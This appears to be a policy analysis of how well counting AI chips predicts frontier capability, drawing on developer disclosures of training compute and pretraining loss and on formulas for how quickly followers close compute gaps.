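If post-training provided a new source of capability, overall progress should have accelerated when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

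Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in the data. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A monitor worried about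 a capability that is harder to grade should not assume that it has sped up as much.

The timing also differed between companies. In a late-2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both accelerations came from the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later. METR, by contrast, tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. The blogger's explanation is plausible, but each company has released few models, and the jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came in February 2025, well before late 2025.

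Whichever explanation is right, progress at one leading company roughly doubled in speed about a year before it did at another. Counting each company's chips would not have shown which company had made the change.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also do better without further training if it writes more before it answers, or if it makes many attempts and combines them or picks the best. An answer with 100 times as many tokens takes about 100 times as much computing.

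Longer reasoning can sometimes stand in for a larger model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by writing many solutions and repeatedly merging them into better ones. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

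The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning, so each gain brings a lasting increase in running costs. He compared the benefits of reinforcement learning and inference using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a high-school mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the full gain from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning.

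Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but not the figure of 10,000. The chart had few points, OpenAI had removed the numbers from its compute axis, and developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since. Reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference.

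The response also shows that these running costs fall over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which is similar to what the price study found. A capability that at first takes enough chips to attract notice may therefore take an ordinary number a year or two later.

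Longer reasoning is easier to detect when it is used to answer more questions. A company that wanted to give every customer answers 100 times as long would need about 100 times as many chips, and the new buildings would be obvious. But a government might have only 1,000 important questions. The model from the previous section runs as ten copies per chip, each writing 50 tokens a second, so a hundred chips could spend a million tokens on each question and finish them all in under six hours.

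### Tools, memory and teams of agents

The software that developers build around a model is often called a scaffold. When the model writes an instruction to run code, the scaffold runs the code and returns the result to the model as text. The scaffold can also give the model a memory, for example by saving notes to a file and later putting them back into the model's input. To create a team of agents, it gives several copies of the model different parts of a job and passes messages between them. None of this changes the model's parameters, so its training compute and pretraining loss stay the same.

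Big Sleep, a Google system for finding security flaws in software, combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans and colleagues also point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 and used it for hacking.

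Building a scaffold takes expertise and some inference for testing, but far less computing than pretraining. Goemans and colleagues cite several groups that did it successfully with few resources. Others can then copy the design as freely as a published training method. Using a scaffold can take more computing than building it, because every agent in a team generates its own tokens, but this looks like any other heavy use of a model. Companies now sell agents to ordinary customers, so even a data centre owner who saw the pattern of use would have trouble recognising a dangerous project.

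Memory could become a bigger problem for monitors if models learned by changing their own parameters during use, an approach called continual learning. At present, a model that learns new tasks this way often gets worse at old ones. If researchers fixed this, a model could improve while serving customers, and monitors might have no separate training run to detect.

### The case against governing single models

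Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements from outside the base model and its standard training. The term covers longer reasoning and scaffolds but not ordinary reinforcement learning. They also include access to restricted assets, such as classified weapons research or undisclosed software flaws, which matters especially between states. The size of these gains is hard to estimate because outsiders can't run the tests. For comparison, they cite work led by Tom Davidson in 2023, in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would.

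The paper questions the practice of testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities and then deciding which safeguards it needs. A developer can try longer reasoning and some scaffolds before release, but it can't anticipate everything that users will build over the following years. Gains made outside the model also help weaker models that anyone can download, which their developers can no longer restrict. The paper recommends that developers ask what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time, instead of looking for a model's absolute limit, and repeat the tests as new techniques appear.

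The base model still limits what a scaffold can do, and the paper acknowledges that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. It also argues that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the frontier stays ahead. Both points are right, but they apply to different threats. A state that wants to surpass its rivals still needs an excellent base model, and usually a large training run to make one, while a group that wants a capability frontier models reached a year or two earlier may be able to download a model and improve it on a few chips.

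The authors also consider having cloud companies watch for unusual inference. They doubt that dangerous work would take enough computing to stand out, and suggest considering spikes in use alongside signs of dangerous content and checks on the customer's identity. This could help against a criminal group that rents chips, but would do little against a government with its own data centres.

### What stays visible in the total

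Using these methods at large scale still takes a lot of hardware. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A developer that wants to do much more of all three has to add hardware, and a monitor can see that expansion without knowing how the developer divides its computing.

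The total stock of chips also limits how many agents can work at once. At ten copies per chip, a million agents working around the clock would need 100,000 H100s, as many as the larger sites in the earlier examples. A state that planned to replace much of its research workforce, or to run cyberattacks against thousands of targets at once, would have trouble hiding that many chips. The limit is much less useful for a task that needs to succeed only once, such as finding a way into one important network. A thousand agents might be enough for that, and they could run on the hundred chips in a shipping container.

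## What developers' own figures from 2024 to 2026 show

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders rarely learn how accurate hardware-based estimates are. Three companies have published figures that allow a partial check: DeepSeek in December 2024, OpenAI in November 2026 and Anthropic in December 2026.

### DeepSeek-V3

The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, according to Josephson. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took about 30.84 million chip-hours on the H100. DeepSeek therefore trained one of the leading models of its day with about an eleventh of the chip time that Meta used, on somewhat worse chips.

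Meta's 16,384 chips would take about 78 days to run 30.84 million chip-hours. DeepSeek could have finished its own run in the same time with about 1,500 chips, few enough to go undetected by satellite.

Someone monitoring AI in July 2024 might have taken Llama 3.1 405B as the standard for a frontier model and assumed that methods would improve 3× a year. They would then have expected an equally good model to take 19.5 million chip-hours to train by December. Even at 60× a year, the highest of the well-known catch-up rates, they would have expected 5.6 million chip-hours, twice what DeepSeek used.

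Chip-hours gave a roughly accurate estimate of training compute. At 40% of peak speed, Meta's chip-hours convert to 4.4×10^25 FLOP, close to the careful count of 4.06×10^25. DeepSeek's convert to about 4×10^24 FLOP, less than half the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A monitor who somehow knew DeepSeek's chip-hours and judged its model by the compute would still have badly underestimated the model's capability.

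Josephson attributes the result to three methods. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts network, so it uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model keeps in memory about earlier tokens. Mixed-precision training does part of the arithmetic in a coarser number format, which the chips can process faster. Josephson adds that the most helpful methods work best at scale, so a developer with Meta's chips would have gained at least as much from them.

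Part of the elevenfold gap reflects Meta's choices. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and one of Scher's critics had already cited it as a model that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. DeepSeek's saving would look smaller next to a more efficient American model. But someone who monitors only chips can't tell which developers are wasteful.

The 2.788 million hours also cover only the final run. They exclude the small trials and failed runs before it, the work on DeepSeek's earlier models, and the training of any other model whose outputs DeepSeek used as data. At $2 an hour, the final run would cost about $5.6 million, which is less than DeepSeek spent developing the training method.

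How much computing DeepSeek used beyond its final training run is uncertain. At the three companies whose spending Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the computing budget for research and development. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, it needed 12 to 29 million chip-hours in all, which 1,400 to 3,300 chips could supply in a year. The whole research programme might then have run on hardware that satellites tend to miss. DeepSeek may have had many more chips than this, since it also served customers and its final run may have taken a smaller share of its computing than at the other companies.

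### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

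Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that such a figure is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in the text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. 机器之心 reports that by November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 (47%) and an unreleased model 0.732 (48%).

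OpenAI associates these small numerical steps with large differences in what models can do. It says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor from four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

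The new rate would leave much less warning time. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half at the old rate and in two and a half months at the new one.

Someone predicting OpenAI's progress from its hardware would probably have been wrong both before and after the break. Training compute for frontier models grew about 5× a year over this period, so they would have expected base models to improve steadily. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other post-training. After GPT-5.2, the loss dropped sharply within months.

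#### A backlog or a faster rate of discovery

Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. If AI systems have begun to speed up the search for pretraining methods, the line could stay steep or get steeper.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in the trend, it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements that its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then used the large stock of computing it already had for one or more bigger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been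 long enough, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew at the usual frontier pace of 15× a year before 2026, and that this growth reduced the loss by 0.022 a year. If each further 15-fold increase reduced the loss by the same amount, a fall of 0.156 a year would take about seven such increases, or about 170 million times more effective compute each year. Nobody's chips or methods improve that fast. It is much more likely that OpenAI's base models were getting far less than the usual 15× a year before 2026, and that the flat part of the record reflects a stall at OpenAI.

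Anthropic's figures point the same way. Kaplan answered OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, and 机器之心 gives the values.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

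Only the shape of this curve is comparable with OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model. The difference may be partly because the last model is unreleased, whereas the others had already reached users. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, also found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR said this contrast may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

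So progress probably accelerated somewhat at both companies, and most of the factor of seven at OpenAI probably came from a two-year backlog of improvements. The backlog explains less about future progress, because a company can apply it only once. But both companies' newest internal models also have lower losses than any model they have released.

For a hardware monitor, gw's explanation is only slightly more reassuring than the alternative. It implies that OpenAI already had the chips it needed, but an internal engineering problem was holding it back. An outsider could have known that the company had room for a much larger run, perhaps for two years, but could not have learned from the chips when the company solved the problem.

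#### Whether the break is real

The shape of the curve may also partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts a passage into 95 tokens instead of 100, an equally good model has the same total loss averaged over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress around 2024 and made the early part of the line too flat, but it would not produce a sharp fall two years later.

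Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers have been training their recent models more heavily on code. OpenAI concedes that the held-out text set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but does not rule it out.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the worry about code on models that anyone can download. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The reasoning models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he corrected for differences between tokenizers. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his estimate of how capability changes at a fixed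 loss stayed much the same whichever he used. This makes Ord's specific objection less likely to be correct, although Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models or its private code.

The more serious puzzle is that two broad measures of capability, Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's own similar index, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. In a short note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of these tokens at first and mainly through pretraining later, so that their total capability rose more steadily than either part. Techkoll presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits Kaplan's figures for o1 and o3.

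None of the published figures shows how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. OpenAI's chart has only dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on that axis, so that outsiders could see how much compute each reduction in loss took.

### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

Two weeks later, on 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute that goes into the company's models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. Faisal reports that Kaplan disclosed the same information in a post that day.

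Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 4×10^25 FLOP to train. With training compute for frontier models growing 5× a year, an observer following the trend would have expected a comparable model in July 2026 to take about 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times the actual amount. An observer who knew that a model had taken 10^26 FLOP, and ranked models by training compute alone, would have placed it at the frontier of early 2025.

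A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100 days on about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A site with that many chips is easy to find. A model that took a third as much compute would need fewer than 10,000 chips over the same period, which is about the size at which satellites stop being a reliable way to find sites. Many more organisations own that many chips than own the hundreds of thousands that a 10^27 FLOP run would need over 100 days.

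*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish has since clarified that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. That would rule out one possible explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining and left out a huge amount of reinforcement learning. McCandlish credits better methods for many of the recent gains. Kaplan goes further, and 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

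Experiments would not count towards any one model's total, so a company can own a very large number of chips and still train its models with fairly modest runs, as the small share of OpenAI's 2024 budget spent on final runs suggests.

#### What the statement leaves open

McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions, which could include the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of the size of AI models, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. McCandlish's statement would still be true if the models below the threshold were mostly earlier ones, such as Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Several of those could have advanced the frontier when they came out.

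Nesov also suspects that Anthropic continued training some older models, and that one of them learned partly from Mythos. If so, a model's total depends on how much of the earlier training Anthropic counted. A small total for a student model would also be a poor guide to what a rival without the teacher would need.

He still had to correct his own numbers after the disclosure, which makes it a useful test of outside estimates. He had thought that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 models with 3×10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit number format, on computing equivalent to 50,000 H100s. Now he guesses 25,000 H100s and a 16-bit format, in which each chip performs half as many operations per second. Each change halves his estimate, so together they reduce it to about 7.5×10^25 FLOP. Satellite images don't show the number format, so a chip count is a poor guide even to the number of FLOP.

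backslashN regards the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these proposals would let researchers share better methods openly, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is under observation. If frontier models need less compute than their designers thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since have cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and the 29,000 chips required are hard to hide in one place. He also expects Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has delayed by at least six weeks, to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That would need more than 400,000 H100s for 100 days, or fewer chips if they were newer.

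These figures are guesses, but the argument behind them is sound within limits. A disclosure about most models is weak evidence about the minimum needed for the best one, but much stronger evidence that capable models, including some that led the field for a few months, fall below a limit that American legislators had chosen to identify frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has favoured a threshold one-tenth as high.

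### How good a guide the chips were

In every case, the developer's arithmetic stayed within the upper limit calculated from its chip count. A watcher would have misjudged how much of that limit the developer used, or how much capability it got from each FLOP.

These two errors can cancel. Someone who assumed that Anthropic trained a model with 10^27 FLOP using typical methods might have judged the model's capability about right despite being wrong about both the compute and the methods, which would give them false confidence in their way of estimating. They could then apply the same assumptions to a rival with a tenth as many chips and conclude that it was well behind, when it might have enough chips for a training run as large as Anthropic's actual one.

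A tenfold safety margin for surprises, which a cautious monitor might add, would have just about covered the DeepSeek and Anthropic cases. DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the chip-hours that a 3× trend predicted, and most of Anthropic's models took less than a tenth of the compute that the trend in training runs implied. No such margin would have helped a monitor date OpenAI's breakthrough in pretraining. A wider margin gives a monitor more sites to worry about, but counting chips doesn't show when a company that has had enough of them for two years learns to use them.

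The three disclosures are also not a fair sample. DeepSeek's figure became famous because it was so low, and OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs while arguing about how to slow AI development. Many other runs may have used about as much compute as outsiders thought, and nobody had a reason to announce it.

Any reasonable list of the largest owners of AI chips would have included OpenAI and Anthropic long before 2026. A monitor could therefore have identified them as companies to watch from their hardware, even though it was a poor guide to what they had achieved. DeepSeek would have been harder to identify, because 1,500 chips would have been enough for its final run and a few thousand might have sufficed for the research behind it. A monitor who looked only at sites with more than 10,000 chips could have missed it.

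## Turning a gap in computing power into a gap in time

A government whose companies have ten times as many chips as a rival will want to know how many months behind the rival is. That depends on the catch-up rate and on how fast the rival adds chips.

### The formula

Suppose the stronger side has just reached some capability with a training run G times as large as any the weaker side can manage. Each year, the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of a, the catch-up rate. After t years it has fallen by a factor of a^t, and the weaker side can match the result once that factor equals G:

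a^t = G, so t = ln G / ln a

If the weaker side also multiplies its own compute by c each year, its supply rises while the requirement falls:

(a × c)^t = G, so t = ln G / (ln a + ln c)

The table uses the rate of 3× a year from the 2024 study of pretraining and the two rates MIRI calculated for recent models, 16× and 60×.

| Catch-up rate per year | Tenfold gap | Tenfold gap, weaker side's compute grows 2.5× a year | Hundredfold gap |
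|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 14 months | 50 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 5.5 months | 13.5 months |

Counting how many times the requirement has to halve gives the same figures. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 halvings, and at 3× a year each halving takes 7.6 months, which gives 25 months. If a monitor misjudges the rival's chips by a factor of two, the time estimate is off by one halving time, which is 7.6, 3 or 2 months at the three rates. Uncertainty about the catch-up rate matters much more. Across MIRI's 80% interval for the next year's rate, 2× to 200×, a tenfold gap takes between 5 and 40 months to close.

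By the same formula, a leader would need a² times the compute of a follower to stay two years ahead, if the follower's compute stays constant. That is 9 times as much compute if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, 256 times at 16×, and 3,600 times at 60×. At the highest rate, a leader would need 360,000 chips to stay two years ahead of a group with 100 chips in a shipping container.

### A hidden site with 1,000 chips

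A monitor can use the same arithmetic for chips it has failed to find. A thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed, perform about 3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP requires about 32 times as much. If algorithmic progress reduces that requirement by 3× a year, the chips could reach the capability in 3.2 years. At 16× a year it would take 15 months, and at 60× a year, 10 months. With 10,000 unmonitored chips, the times would be 13, 5 and 3 months.

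These are the dates when the group could start training, so its finished model would arrive three months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise points out that even a company that understood a competitor's new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

The group could also train for a full year instead of 90 days. The 1,000 chips would then perform 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which narrows the gap from 32 times to 8. If methods improve 3× a year, the group could start earlier and would have its model after about 35 months instead of 41. If methods improve 60× a year, the longer run would finish after 18 months, while waiting for better methods and then training for 90 days would take only 13. When methods improve quickly, a hidden project does best to wait and then train briefly,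 which also leaves less time for anyone to detect the training.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

A follower that reaches the leader's present capability has not necessarily caught up, because the leader has had the same time to improve. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, the follower can now afford that capability (the access effect), while the leader gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

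The researchers imagine three groups: large investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and compute-limited actors such as academics and individuals. The table gives these groups invented amounts of training compute and applies a rate of 3× a year. Capability X takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and the more advanced capability Y takes 10^27.

| Group | Compute for one run | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
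|---|---|---|---|
| Large investors | 10^26 FLOP | Now | After 25 months |
| Secondary actors | 10^25 FLOP | After 25 months | After 50 months |
| Compute-limited actors | 10^24 FLOP | After 50 months | After 75 months |

Within about four years, X has spread from the richest developers to everyone in the table. But the richest developers reach Y in the same month that the secondary actors reach X, so their lead over the secondary actors is still 25 months. Improvements that help everyone equally don't shorten that lead.

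The lead grows if the richest companies also buy chips faster than their rivals. If the leader's compute grows 5× a year and the follower's grows 2.5×, a tenfold gap would become fortyfold in two years. At a catch-up rate of 3×, the follower's lag would grow from 14 months to 22, and at 16× it would grow from 7.5 months to 12. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had not changed much by April 2026, but could widen over the following two or three years because of export controls and the huge American building programme.

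Pilz and colleagues measure cost in dollars, so their version includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Together, the two causes cut the cost by about 3.8× a year. An estimate that starts from a rival's budget should include falling chip prices as growth in c, but one that starts from a count of the rival's chips should leave them out, because falling prices don't affect a stock that isn't growing.

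#### When the leader's progress gives no protection

The performance effect fades when a task has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now of little use. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, others can catch up. A similar limit may apply to some dangerous uses of AI. A group with a model good enough to help it carry out a particular attack may not care that a rival has a much better one.

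Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others. Leaders can use this time to build defences with their better models, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, which Heim and Pilz think may be true of biotechnology. For a government worried about one fixed capability, t in the formula roughly estimates the critical period. The lead that remains at the end of that period also matters to a government worried about falling behind a rival state.

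Some capabilities have no critical period of this kind. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A single H100 could do that much computation in about three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a part in developing biological weapons. The 1,000-chip site could train such a tool immediately, and counting a rival's chips would not show how soon it could have one.

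### What can make the estimate wrong

The formula treats progress as smooth, but Pilz and colleagues note that it usually comes as separate inventions. A follower with a tenth of the compute it needs might make no progress for a year, then close the gap on the day it adopts a method ten times as efficient. The calculated time is an average over many such cases, so it is a poor basis for promising that no follower will catch up before a certain date.

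It also assumes that the follower learns of each method as soon as anyone finds it. If every method arrives d years late, the wait becomes

t = d + ln G / ln a

Others typically seem to need several months to reproduce an important advance. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's improved protein predictor, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published only limited information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

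At 16× a year, a seven-month delay would lengthen the time needed to close a tenfold compute gap from 10 months to 17. A monitor using a measured catch-up rate should add less than seven months, because real followers faced such delays too, so the measurements already include some of their effect. If a method never leaks, the follower has to find its own. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute discover methods faster than their richer competitors. Having little compute may push these companies towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, but they can run fewer experiments and usually pay researchers less.

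Methods may also improve more slowly for small projects. Cunningham and colleagues gave a rate of 1.5× a year for small training runs, and at that rate a tenfold gap in computing power would last 68 months. But the 1,000-chip site's training runs would be large enough for methods to improve faster than that.

#### Help from the leader's own models

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably by less than tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, a tenfold gap in compute shrinks to 3.3-fold. The wait then falls from 25 months to 13 at a catch-up rate of 3× a year, or from 10 months to 5 at 16×. The higher catch-up rates already reflect some distillation, so applying the full saving to them would count part of it twice.

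Among followers, a group that needs one narrow skill can save much more computing power than a state that wants a good general model. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1.

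Leaders can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new American limits on the use of overseas data centres were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The two restrictions took effect together, so we can't tell from the delay how much distillation had been contributing.

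Losing access to compute can put a developer further behind just by slowing its releases. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

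### How long followers have taken

Two pairs of models allow a fairly direct check, because Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of both models in each pair. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored within a point of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed at about the same level in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

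| Leader and follower | Ratio of training compute | Predicted lag at 3×, 16× and 60× a year | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and R1 | 10 | 25, 10 and 7 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 and V4 Pro | 6.8 | 21, 8 and 6 months | 8.5 months |

In both cases, a rate of 3× a year predicts a much longer lag than the actual one. The actual lags correspond to catch-up rates of about 125× and 15× a year. The first rate is less trustworthy because DeepSeek had released an earlier R1 in January that already rivalled o1 on some benchmarks, so it must have begun work on reasoning well before then. The second depends on a speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute. The rate would be about 6× if OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and about 39× if it used twice as much.

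#### Lags across many models

Broader comparisons of leaders and followers cover many models but don't measure their compute. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, it measured the lag from the last date on which no leading model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient because an open model can pass it with a slightly lower score. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months.

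The difference in scores averaged 8 points, which suggests a longer lag of about seven months, since the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year. A separate analysis by Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest was the wait for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of catch-up rate. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included some that were not public, and put V4 Pro eight months behind. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but solved 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI's result is the better guide for a monitor,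 because a developer can train for public tests and choose which scores to publish.

Lags in hacking ability have been of similar length. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. Despite that lag, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

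#### Looking back and looking ahead

Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The formula instead estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures agree if both sides improve at the same pace, but the formula's is longer if the follower improves more slowly or the leader has just made a jump.

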